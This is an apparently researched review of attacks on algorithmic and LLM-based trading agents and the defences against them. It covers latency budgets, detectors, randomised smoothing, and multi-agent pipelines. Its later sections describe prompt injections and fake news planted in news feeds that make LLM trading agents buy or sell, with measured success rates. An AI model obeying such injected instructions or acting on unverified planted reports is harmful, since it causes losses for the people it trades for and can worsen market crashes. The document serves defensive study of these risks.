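The minimum in the formula covers only the conditions in $\Theta$, so the training offers no guarantee against anything the simulated opponent can't do. Spooner and Savani's simulator has no order book, so their opponent can't place misleading orders.

In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) built a simulated opponent that a trading agent could be trained against. Its only means of attack was to buy and sell in the same simulated exchange as its victim. It attacked three trading agents, including one from an industrial partner, and reduced their profits by an average of 88%, 74% and 67%. Only 10% to 18% of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the attacker. The rest came mainly from bad decisions, apparently because the attacker's orders made the order book look unlike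 anything the victims had been trained on.

The attacker started with as much money as its victim and lost 40% of it against the industrial agent. That was more than the victim lost, unless the victim normally earned more than 60% of its capital in one day. The attacker also saw every decision the victim made, which would be hard to arrange on an exchange with anonymous orders. Ataiefard and Hemmati suggest using their attacker to develop a defence, but they did not try it.

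Real opponents may also find tactics that a simulator's designer never considered. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites an artificial market in which a search algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump scheme: it pushed up the price to attract trend-following traders, then sold to them. A simulated opponent that sets the drift can imitate the rise and fall in price, but not the false signals in the order book that may accompany it.

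A more powerful simulated opponent exposes the trading agent to more threats, but it can make the agent too cautious. Spooner and Savani suspect that combining a strong opponent with inventory penalties produces market makers that try not to trade at all. A developer therefore has to decide which attacks are plausible enough to include.

The simulator also needs protection. Patel notes that developers often build simulators from public software, and that an attacker who alters this software can change the data or rewards from which an agent learns. The agent would then be compromised before it starts trading in the real market.

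## How much time does a trading system have for a defence?

The quickest strategies, run by a small number of firms, have a few tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to spare, which rules out almost any check between receiving a price and sending an order. Most other trading algorithms have milliseconds, seconds or even minutes, which is generally enough time for a defence.

### Races between the fastest firms

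Speed matters most when several firms see the same opportunity at once. If index futures jump in Chicago, related shares elsewhere are briefly too cheap, and the first order to arrive gets the bargain. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races to trade first on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary order-book data show only the winning orders, because an order that arrives too late never changes the book. The study therefore used every message, including those for failed orders, for the 350 largest UK companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015.

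Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had about one race a minute. The winner's median lead over the first loser was 46 microseconds, and the most common lead was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 90% of races, the lead was under 200 microseconds. A firm that added a 50-microsecond check to every order could therefore lose about half the races it now wins.

The average race was worth only about £2, but there were about 54,000 a day in FTSE 100 shares. The most successful firm won 21% of them, so losing half of those races instead would cost it roughly £11,000 a day on this exchange alone.

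Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. Under the researchers' broadest definition, which allowed up to three milliseconds between rivals, they made up 44%, so more than half of trading still took place outside races. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The margins seem to have shrunk since then. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives reaction times on Eurex, its derivatives exchange. The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 nanoseconds between a market data message going out and an order coming back. In the busiest products, around ten leading firms respond within 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own systems add no more than 43. This isn't the same measure as the London one, which compared winners with losers.

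A message's price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after its first bit. Some firms start sending an order before they have finished reading the message, as Eurex's chief operating officer explains in Global Trading's *The need for speed*. If early markers in the message show it is uninteresting, the firm can redirect the order to an address where the exchange's network discards it. A firm can't check a price it hasn't received, so a strategy this fast has to do most of its checking afterwards.

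### Slower kinds of trading

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) collected typical latencies from earlier studies and timed one LLM trading agent, TradingAgents. It is a popular open-source program in which several language models act as analysts, researchers and traders.

| Kind of trading | Typical latency |
|---|---|
| High-frequency | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Other algorithmic | Under 0.1 seconds |
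| Within the day | About 1 second |
| Daily or longer | About 10 seconds |
| TradingAgents | Over 240 seconds |

These figures measure how long systems usually take, which may be much less than the time available. A strategy that reads closing prices and trades the next morning has all night to check those prices.

The TradingAgents figure is the median of five runs in the program's fastest configuration, and many users will therefore wait longer. In four minutes, the $141 share from the earlier examples typically moves by about 20 cents. A five-second check would add about 2% to the decision time and make very little difference to the price.

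The agent's slowness is dangerous because a crash can begin and end while it is still deciding, but a faster model may make the crash worse. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 LLM agents and a large wave of selling from outside. The price fell by 17% when the agents decided every four minutes and by 36% when they decided every minute, because the faster agents joined the selling sooner.

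### How long a model takes to run

Many defences run a model more than once, so their delay depends on how long one run takes. Counting the multiplications in a run gives a rough estimate of that time. A network with 17 inputs and five layers of 64 units needs about 18,000, which an ordinary processor core performing 10 billion multiplications a second would finish in about two microseconds. General-purpose machine learning software can add much more than that in overhead.

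Order-book models can be far larger. If a network takes 6,000 numbers as input, as in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment, and its first layer has 1,000 units, that layer alone needs six million multiplications. The same processor core would take 0.6 milliseconds to do them.

A specialised chip can do many multiplications at once. Suppose it performs 300 million steps a second and multiplies all of a layer's inputs in one step. Adding the 64 products in pairs takes six more steps, so each layer takes seven steps and five layers take 35, or about 120 nanoseconds. Even this idealised figure for a small network is nearly three times the 43 nanoseconds that the fastest Eurex firms add.

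A firm that waits for a neural network before each order has therefore probably given up on the fastest races. Those races need little forecasting, since every participant can see the opportunity. The strategies with the least time for a defence may therefore have the least need to protect a complex alpha model, although they still need protection against false prices.

### How much delay each defence adds

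The table assumes that one run of any model takes one microsecond. The third column applies if the firm has enough hardware to do all the runs at once.

| Defence | Added delay, runs in sequence | Added delay, runs in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | None |
| One detector | 1 microsecond | Almost none |
| Second copy of the exchange's feed | 1.7 microseconds | 1.7 microseconds |
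| Ensemble of ten models | 9 microseconds | Very little |
| Randomised smoothing with 1,000 copies | 1 millisecond | Very little |
| Slower link from another continent | 9 milliseconds | 9 milliseconds |

Adversarial training adds no calculations at decision time, so even a firm that can't spare a microsecond can use it.

A detector can read the data at the same time as the alpha model. The order then waits for whichever finishes last, so a detector no slower than the model adds almost no delay. Some checks are even quicker because the firm can prepare them in advance. For example, it can calculate the highest and lowest acceptable next price before that price arrives, so it only has to make two comparisons when it does.

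An ensemble averages the forecasts of several separately trained models or puts them to a vote, so an attacker has to fool most of the models at once. This may not be hard if the models share data and code, as the three networks in the 2021 experiment did. Ten similar models could take ten times the computing of one and provide little extra protection.

More hardware can't shorten the wait for a second source. Deutsche Börse sends two copies of its feed through separate halves of its network, and the second typically starts about 1.7 microseconds after the first for futures and shares. Even this short wait is about 40 times the 43-nanosecond margin. A firm could compare the copies to detect a change made on one path, but not an error from the server that sends both.

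Data from another continent can take much longer to confirm. Some firms in Frankfurt receive US price signals by short-wave radio 9 milliseconds before they arrive by microwave and fibre-optic cable, according to *The Long and the Short End of the Latency Spectrum* (Schlamp, 2023). The radio links carry very little data and depend on the weather. A firm that waited for the cable to confirm each radio signal would lose its entire 9-millisecond lead, which is nearly 200 times the median lead in the London races.

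### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's forecasts over many noisy copies of an input, is the slowest of the computational defences. A perturbation that works only on one exact input will fail on most of the noisy copies. If the model is linear, however, the noise averages out and smoothing leaves the forecast unchanged.

The method's main attraction is a mathematical guarantee that holds however cleverly the attacker chose the perturbation. Liu and colleagues proved one for models that forecast several series at once and give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. Let $G(r)$ be the probability that the smoothed forecast is at or below $r$, and $G_\delta(r)$ the same probability after an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. Then

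$$\sup_r |G(r)-G_\delta(r)| \le \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $d$ is the number of series, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and $\|\delta\|$ is the overall size of the perturbation. The left-hand side is the largest change in any of these probabilities. More noise gives a stronger guarantee, but it also hides more of the genuine signal.

In the feed-tampering example, an attacker who changes each of 25 prices by 3.6 cents creates a total perturbation of $\sqrt{25}\times 3.6=18$ cents. To guarantee that no probability changes by more than 10 percentage points, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of $1.80. A tighter calculation, which compares the noisy inputs before and after the attack, reduces this to about 72 cents. That is still more than the share typically moves in the whole 25 minutes, so the model would have trouble detecting any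 pattern in the prices.

The guarantee limits how far an attack can shift the forecast's probabilities, but the forecast can still be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit the change in the average forecast, because a few extreme outcomes can move an average a long way.

Liu and colleagues tested smoothing on traffic and electricity data, adding noise in proportion to each value. Their theorem assumes noise of the same size everywhere, so it doesn't directly cover these tests. They had also trained the smoothed model on noisy data, so comparing it with noisy training alone shows the effect of the averaging. Smoothing reduced the forecast error in 12 of 20 attacked settings and increased it in eight. Most of the differences were small, but the largest reduction was 20% and the largest increase 22%, both on electricity data.

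Smoothing's extra runs added little protection in these tests. Under the strongest attack on the traffic data, the error with smoothing was 0.424, more than twice the error after training against a simulated attacker. Price data might give different results, but these tests give little reason to prefer the slower method.

If each run takes one microsecond, processing 1,000 noisy copies of an input one after another takes a millisecond. That is 22 times the median lead in the London races and more than 20,000 times the 43-nanosecond margin at Eurex. With 100 copies of the model running in parallel, the firm could finish in 10 microseconds. With 1,000, it would need one microsecond plus the time to average the results. It could generate the random noise beforehand. The firm can therefore remove most of the delay by paying for more hardware, but the total can't fall below the time for a single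 run.

Using fewer copies takes less computation. If each copy votes for a rise or a fall, the standard error of the vote share is at most 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 copies and 5 points with 100. A hundred copies may be enough when the vote is clear, and the firm could choose not to trade when it is close.

### Is a detector too slow?

Nehemya and colleagues report no timings to support their warning that a complex detector could be too slow for high-frequency trading. Their experiment would also leave a detector far more time than the warning suggests, because its networks used one-minute data to forecast five minutes ahead.

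The cost of waiting depends on how quickly the predicted move happens. The $141 share moves an average of about 19 cents, up or down, in five minutes. A model that predicts the direction correctly two-thirds of the time would gain about 6 cents per share before trading costs, if it is equally accurate on large and small moves. If that gain builds up evenly over the five minutes, waiting one second costs about 0.02 cents per share. Even if the whole gain built up evenly over the first ten seconds, the same wait would cost only about 0.6 cents per share.

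A one-second allowance is generous, because a small detector on an ordinary processor should need only microseconds, or perhaps milliseconds with slow software. The trader could even run 1,000-copy smoothing on a small network and wait a few seconds for prices from a second supplier. But extra time would not have made the detectors in the 2021 experiment reliable.

The order-book experiment leaves less time for a defence, but still some. Goldblum and colleagues' models forecast ten seconds ahead from data recorded every 10 milliseconds. A detector the size of the 0.6-millisecond network described above could finish between two updates. Running that network 1,000 times in sequence would take 0.6 seconds, or 6% of the forecast period, which could be a serious delay if prices react quickly. In that case, the firm would need parallel hardware or fewer copies.

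A firm can measure how delay affects its own strategy by replaying old market data with every order delayed by a microsecond, then a millisecond, then a second. The replay will show how quickly the model's advantage disappears, but not how other traders would have reacted.

A sensible system would check new orders but let cancellations through immediately, because a market maker that has offered to sell at an outdated price needs to cancel the offer before someone accepts it. In the London data, a cancellation won about 10% of the races.

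### Checking while the system trades

A firm that can't delay its orders can run any check in parallel with trading, including a comparison of a fast data feed with a slower one. Each new message goes to both the alpha model and a slower checking system. The model trades without waiting, and if the checker finds a problem, it blocks further orders and cancels any still in the book. The firm can therefore use large detectors and smoothing, even in high-frequency trading.

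The drawback is that some orders may trade before the halt, and the firm can't undo them. If it sends $n$ orders a second, each for $q$ shares, and loses $c$ on every share, its expected loss over a delay of $T$ seconds is

$$\text{loss}=n\,q\,c\,T.$$

Suppose a misled system trades 100 orders a second, each for 100 shares, and loses one cent per share. It loses $100 a second.

| Time until the halt | Loss |
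|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | $0.10 |
| 1 second | $100 |
| 1 minute | $6,000 |
| 250 minutes | $1.5 million |

The last row shows the time needed to collect ten separate 25-minute windows, as in the earlier rule that stops trading after five alarms. In this example, the time a detector needs to gather evidence matters far more than its calculation time. A faster chip would save a few cents, while recognising the attack from one window instead of ten would save over a million dollars. Comparing feeds can be faster, because a lasting mismatch can reveal a false price within seconds.

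The formula assumes a steady flow of orders, but a burst can do more damage. Deutsche Börse lets a single fast connection send up to 250 transactions a second, and a system could send them all within the first millisecond. In the example, the firm could then lose up to $250, instead of 10 cents, before a halt that takes one millisecond. It could lose even more on one very large order, so it also needs a fast check in the trading path that limits order size.

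A firm that stops placing new orders still owns the shares it has already bought. If the false data made it buy 100,000 shares, it loses $10,000 for every ten-cent fall in the price. Selling them at once could push the price down further.

An LLM trading agent needs a separate check because its main model is too slow to stop a loss. The check can use simple rules about prices and positions, without waiting for the language model. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a halt of this kind limited the average fall after a fake headline to about 1%, compared with nearly 10% without it.

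## Which defences work for trading agents that read news?

An LLM trading agent acts on text that anyone may have written. Using a more capable model gives only partial protection against fake news, and having several models debate gives almost no protection. The best defence so far is a pipeline in which one model weighs reports from several others before a trade. It cut the attack success rate from 75% to 9%, but nobody seems to have tested how often it ignores genuine breaking news.

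### From headline to order

IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an early text attack, from 2022, on models that predicted share prices partly from tweets. The attacker only had to quote an influential user's tweet and change a word or two.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple LLM agent from 130 lines of code and a small model, GPT-4o-mini. For each decision, the program prompts the model with the share's recent prices, technical indicators (standard summaries of price moves), the news, the agent's current holding and its available cash, and instructs it to trade in the direction of the trend. The model replies in a fixed format that gives the action (buy, sell or hold), the number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss, so software can turn the reply into an order without anyone reading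 it.

An attacker can plant either prompt injections in the news, such as text telling the model to ignore its trading rules, or false facts, such as a report that a chief executive has been arrested. An agent that acts on a false report breaks none of its rules, because its job is to treat news as evidence.

### False facts and false instructions

Wang and Saxena compared the two on 15 US stocks, in a study of about 10,000 trading decisions. Their attacker could post text in public but knew nothing about the agent's model or prompt. An attack succeeded if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares.

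| Text added to the news | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A false fact | 79.1% |
| Fake technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague talk of good or bad sentiment | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| Instructions to the model | 13.8% |

The agent never changed its decision in 150 repeat runs without an attack, so random variation doesn't explain these results. Some of the instructions were meant to misuse tools that this agent didn't have, but leaving those out raises the last figure only to 16%. Two false reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time.

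Other researchers have found lower success rates for fake news. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that 69% of the fake items generated by a system called AutoRedTrader reached an agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade.

Simple precautions had mixed results in Wang and Saxena's tests. Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not weaken the effect of a false report at all. These headlines were about the market in general, so the test doesn't show what would happen if genuine reports about the same company contradicted the fake. The agent did ignore most stories that named a different company, and attacks using them succeeded only 7% of the time.

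Attacks succeeded 28% of the time on average when the agent was told to trade conservatively, compared with 70% under an aggressive setting. The conservative setting stopped every attack on three stocks that the agent would otherwise have left alone, but 70% of attacks still worked on two that it planned to buy. Attacks using fake indicators showed the opposite pattern in the main test. They succeeded 91% of the time when the agent planned to do nothing and 12% when it planned to buy. A firm therefore has to test a defence in both situations.

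### Does a more capable model help?

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two more capable models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, using five stocks.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Invented sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average over all attacks | 65% | 44% | 45% |

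GPT-4o resisted the fake indicators and invented sources completely, probably because it could compare them with the real indicators in its prompt. It had nothing to check false facts against, such as a report of an arrest, and these still worked 93% of the time.

The researchers conclude that GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, is no better a defence. Its average result supports this, but false facts worked on it less than half as often as on GPT-4o. The false arrest report never worked for the two stocks GPT-5 had no plan to trade, but it worked 33% to 100% of the time for the other three. Except for false facts, each figure in the table comes from only 15 runs, and GPT-5's results vary more between runs, so some of the changes may be due to chance. GPT-5 was over a year old when the study appeared, and newer models may do better.

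The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 could also be too favourable, because the test program labelled the fake item as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled fake, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. A firm that tests its agent with labelled attacks may therefore be measuring the model's response to the label instead of its ability to resist fake news.

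### Replaying four real hoaxes

Wang and Saxena's companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three newer models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The other hoaxes were the false 2013 report about the White House from the Associated Press's hacked account, a fake 2022 tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. The researchers told each model that it held 300 shares and showed it recent prices along with the hoax. The table gives the share of decisions in which the model sold.

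| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet | At most 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | At most 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the White House and Pentagon reports, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the news needed confirmation. This caution was not reliable. Luna sold on the Emulex release every time, and in a separate test it sold in 77% of cases after an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company.

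Testing on old hoaxes can also make a model look more sceptical than it is. The researchers had replaced Barack Obama's name in the Associated Press tweet with "the President". With the original name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. It had apparently memorised the event, which wouldn't help it recognise a new hoax.

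### Several models instead of one

Many trading agents divide the work between several language models. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks, with one example of each kind of false information.

| Arrangement | False facts | Fake indicators | Average over five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 12% | 28% | 28% |
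| Three analysts, then aggregator, then trader | 12% | 3% | 9% |
| Three analysts debate, then trader | 100% | 78% | 74% |

In the most successful arrangement, called a star, one analyst covers the company's finances, one covers technical indicators and one covers market sentiment. An aggregator weighs their reports and sends a summary to the trader. The false story still appeared in at least one report in every run, but the aggregator included doubts in its summary, and the trader usually did nothing.

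In the debate, the analysts exchanged views over two rounds and often came to agree on the false story. The trader then saw three matching opinions, all based on one fake report.

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four arrangements of trading agents on four large US companies and bitcoin, and found that none was always the safest. Their attacker altered 10% of the items that one of three analysts read, either replacing news stories with false ones or adding instructions to social media posts. The table shows how often this produced the trade the attacker wanted. The analysts' reports went to a vote in the first row and to GPT-4.1 in the others. The star arrangement may not work as well elsewhere, because the study's default procedure labelled the fakes as adversarial, which could have made the analysts more suspicious.

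| Arrangement | False news, aiming for a sale | Instructions, aiming for a sale | False news, aiming for a purchase | Instructions, aiming for a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 1.6% | 44.2% | 51.2% |
| Analysts revise each other's work, then one model decides | 1.7% | 4.1% | 14.2% | 28.1% |
| Analysts work in sequence | 5.2% | 10.5% | 41.6% | 44.8% |
| One model reads all three reports and decides | 5.6% | 21.0% | 23.6% | 33.2% |

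The arrangement in the last row is the closest to the star, but it lacks a separate trader after the aggregator. Of the four arrangements, it was the most vulnerable to attacks aimed at triggering a sale. The results also varied by model. With Qwen3, an open-weight model, 67% of false-news attacks aimed at triggering a purchase succeeded against the same arrangement, although this figure is based on only 45 decisions.

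Majority voting worked very well against forced sales and badly against forced purchases. The honest analysts rarely wanted to sell, so they outvoted the one who had read the fake news. But on 44.6% of the days when an attack could have changed the decision to a purchase, at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy, so one misled analyst was enough to make a majority. False news succeeded at almost the same rate, 44.2%.

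In every row, injected instructions were a more effective attack than false news, the reverse of Wang and Saxena's result. The two tests differ in several ways, notably that Na and colleagues gave the instructions to an analyst agent that summarises social media, not to a trading agent with a strict trading rule. A firm that splits the work between models therefore still needs protection against prompt injection.

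The model that makes the final decision needs the most protection. When Na and colleagues placed an attack directly in front of the final risk manager's input, it succeeded at least 95% of the time, whatever the earlier analysts had concluded. An outsider who can only publish news would find this much harder. Despite this weakness, all four multi-model arrangements resisted attacks better than a single model. With GPT-4.1, attacks meant to trigger a purchase succeeded 29% to 48% of the time against these arrangements, compared with 70% against a single model.

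### Robust or just inactive?

An agent that never trades is immune to fake news, so a low attack success rate can be misleading. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on cryptocurrency prices, first with genuine data and then with noise and false trading signals added. Seven models scored about 33 out of 100 in every condition. The researchers suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought and held. Gemma 3 27B scored highest on genuine data, at 63, but fell to 34 with noise added.

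An agent can trade actively and still be robust, though. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 appeared to trade actively, and their scores stayed close to 47 throughout. Yuan and colleagues manipulated prices, not news, so these models might still be misled by a false story.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of agent over one month of US share prices. One chose its own tools and analysis, while the other followed a fixed sequence of steps.

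| Agent and news | Return over the month | Average share of capital invested |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form, no added news | 7.81% | 75% |
| Free-form, genuine news | 11.59% | 84% |
| Free-form, fake news | 5.26% | 69% |
| Fixed sequence, fake news | 5.83% | 27% |

The fixed-sequence agent had much smaller swings in value, but Yan and colleagues attribute this to its structure rather than to any ability to recognise fake news. It kept nearly three-quarters of its money in cash, so a bad decision could do less damage.

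The simplest defence is to stop reading news. For the free-form agent, that would have cost 3.8 percentage points in a month of genuine news and saved 2.6 points in a month of fakes. On these figures, the agent should keep reading unless it is under attack more than about 60% of the time. This is a rough estimate, and one month of trading is far too little to rely on.

Inactivity could also explain part of the star pipeline's success. Wang and Saxena checked for this and found that, without an attack, the star made the same decision as the single model on all eight stocks. But only one of those decisions was to trade, so the check could easily have missed a pipeline that was somewhat too passive.

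### What a text filter can't do

A filter could check each story and block suspicious ones before the agent reads them. Most existing filters look for instructions aimed at the model, so they can miss a false report of an arrest, which contains none.

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can tell a good fake from a true first report by reading the text alone. The two can have the same wording, style and level of detail, and differ only in whether the event happened.

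Suppose a filter blocks a share $r$ of fakes and a share $f$ of genuine breaking stories. If $D$ is the largest gap that any test of the text could achieve between the two shares, then

$$r - f \le D.$$

If fakes are identical in style to real reports, $D$ is zero, and the filter blocks both equally often. If $D$ is 10 percentage points, a filter that catches 90% of fakes also blocks at least 80% of genuine breaking stories.

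In the researchers' experiment, removing either the named source or the urgent phrasing from one false report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Genuine breaking news contains the same features, so a filter that blocked them would also block reports of real events. The experiment used only one stock for each report, and a report can sometimes succeed without a named source. The three models in the companion study sold in 77% to 100% of cases after an unsourced report of an investigation.

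The argument applies only to a filter that judges each unverified story separately, from its text alone, and not to a system that also checks other sources, the publisher's identity or market data. Even such a filter can catch a careless attacker. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways human readers couldn't see, using look-alike letters from other alphabets or hidden text. The look-alike letters misled FinBERT, a language model for financial text, 99% of the time, and the hidden text did so 67% of the time. An attack on a single day reduced a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Genuine headlines should rarely contain either alteration, so a filter should be able to standardise the letters and delete the hidden text with few false alarms.

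Another option is to examine the model instead of the news story. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment with language models that set prices, in which a rival changed how market data was presented but not the numbers. Measurements of the models' internal activity could distinguish attacked runs from normal ones, but detecting an attack did not by itself show whether the run had produced harmful prices.

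Wang and Saxena propose judging every defence by its attack success rate at a fixed false positive rate, measured on realistic news. Without the false positive rate, a filter that blocks all news would look perfect. Ideally, researchers would report how both rates change as the filter becomes stricter, so that others can compare defences that block the same share of genuine news.

The star pipeline has not fully passed this test. The researchers measured a false positive rate of about zero, but on ordinary days, when there was no dramatic news to ignore. Its analysts all read the same feed, so if a true report of an arrest had the same wording as the fake and prices had not yet reacted, the pipeline would receive the same input and should respond in the same way. A pipeline that ignores 88% of false arrest reports would then ignore about 88% of true ones, at least until more evidence arrived.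 That may be acceptable for a long-term investor, but not for a trader who hopes to profit from being early.

### Checking the story

More reliable protection has to come from outside the text. Wang and Saxena rated 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that combined provenance (a record of where each story came from) with corroboration by another source. Seven had no protection against manipulated news. Of the eight with partial protection, two used selected or simulated data, and six combined several opinions by methods such as voting, ranking or debate. The debate result suggests that some of these eight were rated too highly. The ratings describe research papers, and commercial systems may have controls that their owners don't publish.

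The main study lists five remedies. Only one has been through an experiment with fake news and real language models.

| Remedy | Tested? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on statements the company has signed or filed officially | No | Misses true stories until the company confirms them |
| Wait for an independent source | Only in a simulated market that assumed the check worked | Delay, and missed exclusives |
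| Require more evidence for larger trades | No | An extra model call, and less profit from early true news |
| Trade less when the source is doubtful | No | Smaller profits, and a change to the agent's output format |
| Let an aggregator weigh several analysts | Yes, 75% to 9% | Two more steps before each trade, and possibly missed news |

An agent that required the company's own signature on its statements would have caught the Emulex and Eli Lilly hoaxes. A signature from the news service would not have exposed the Emulex hoax, because the fake release went out through a genuine press-release service. All four hoaxes came through channels that looked legitimate, and Wang and Saxena expect that all of them would have passed a check of the source's label alone. Company signatures can't help with a report of an explosion at the White House, because no company would issue it. An agent that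 accepted only statements signed by companies would have to ignore wars, disasters and most political news. The system of signatures needed for company news doesn't exist yet.

Corroboration covers more kinds of news, but as with price feeds, the second source has to be independent. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a fake into each of two separate newsrooms, the chance of getting it into both is 1%, but if the second newsroom copies the first, the chance is still 10%. The agent can't judge independence by counting sources in its feed, because invented sources that agreed with each other fooled it 62% of the time. In the companion study's simulated market, a fake headline still caused a crash in at least 88% of runs even when corroboration failed for only half of the 400 agents.

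Waiting for a second source could take anywhere from seconds to hours, and a true exclusive may not have one until the price has moved.

Limiting the size of a trade avoids this wait. In Wang and Saxena's tests, fake news typically led an agent with $20,000 to spend about $16,000 of it. If the firm allows only $2,000 on an unconfirmed story and the price moves 5% the wrong way, the loss is $100 instead of $800. The agent also gives up seven-eighths of its early profit when a story is true, but it can buy more once another source confirms it. The limit should cover all unconfirmed stories together, because otherwise an attacker could publish several. The researchers expect firms to adopt limits like this first, since they need no cooperation from companies or news services.

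The agent can't apply any of these rules unless it knows where each story came from. A firm that wants to check the rules afterwards also needs a record of which stories led to which trade. Among the systems that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviewed, only NextFund logged the path from evidence to trade.

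## Do limits outside the model contain the damage when it is fooled?

Limits outside the model work well against an attack that makes trading agents do something sudden and large. In a simulated market with 400 LLM trading agents, an automatic freeze reduced the price drop after a fake headline from 9.6% to 1.1%. Limits are much less effective against an attack that causes many losing trades of ordinary size.

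These controls act on orders, prices and positions, so they don't have to detect an attack. They should work equally well against accidents, and the best evidence from real markets comes from two accidents, a software fault and a typing mistake.

### Where each limit sits

| Control | Where it sits | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Firm and exchange | An order priced too far from the market | Blocks the order |
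| Order-size limit | Firm and exchange | Too many shares or too much money in one order | Blocks the order |
| Message limit or throttle | Firm | Too many orders, or too many repeats of one strategy | Stops further orders |
| Position or loss cap | Firm or broker | A total holding or loss above a set amount | Blocks new orders |
| Kill switch | Firm | A person or an automatic rule | Stops the algorithm and can cancel its open orders |
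| Exchange pause | Exchange | A price at the edge of its permitted band | Stops everyone's trading in that share |

The firm's price, size and message limits follow the list in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European trading rules. Exchanges repeat the price and size checks on every order they receive, as the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* sets out. An exchange can therefore reject an order that passed the firm's own checks.

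A firm can set a limit as a hard block, which a trader can't override, or as a soft block, which only shows a warning. It also has to choose where the limit gets its data. A price collar that uses the same tampered feed as the model will accept an order at the false price. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating losses from broker or exchange data, never from anything the language model has read.

A study that rated 15 published designs for trading agents found few limits outside the language model. None of the designs describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside it. Those seven also can't send orders to a broker, so anyone who connects one to a real account would have to add the limits too.

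US exchanges pause trading in individual shares under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which permits trading only within a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes. The band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. For the $141 share in the earlier examples, a 5% band would run from $133.95 to $148.05. If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, and no band applies outside regular hours, when companies often publish news.

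### A simulated market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a share with a constant true value of $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Each LLM agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, with the agents' decisions staggered.

The agents copied the behaviour of Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, the three models from the hoax tests. The researchers had measured how often each model bought or sold at various prices, with and without a fake headline, and gave the agents the same probabilities. When an agent decided to sell, it sold everything in one order, as the models usually did.

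The researchers tested three shocks, with 50 runs for each model and setting:

- A fake headline reports that regulators are investigating the company. Without agents, it lowers the price by 0.1%.
- An outside seller disposes of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% without agents.
- An outside seller disposes of 220,000 shares over five minutes. This lowers the price by 9.2% without agents, about as much as the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within an hour.

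The two selling shocks are easy to check by hand. Selling 120,000 shares in ten minutes is 200 a second, and the value traders buy at that rate once the price is $2.50 too low. The same calculation gives a fall of $9.17 for the larger shock.

The 400 agents also hold 120,000 shares between them, but after a fake headline they sell most of these within about four minutes. If the sales were spread evenly, the price would fall by roughly 6%. The simulated fall was 9.6%, probably because each agent sells in a single order and the simulation makes prices more sensitive to orders when the market is volatile. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

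### What each control prevented

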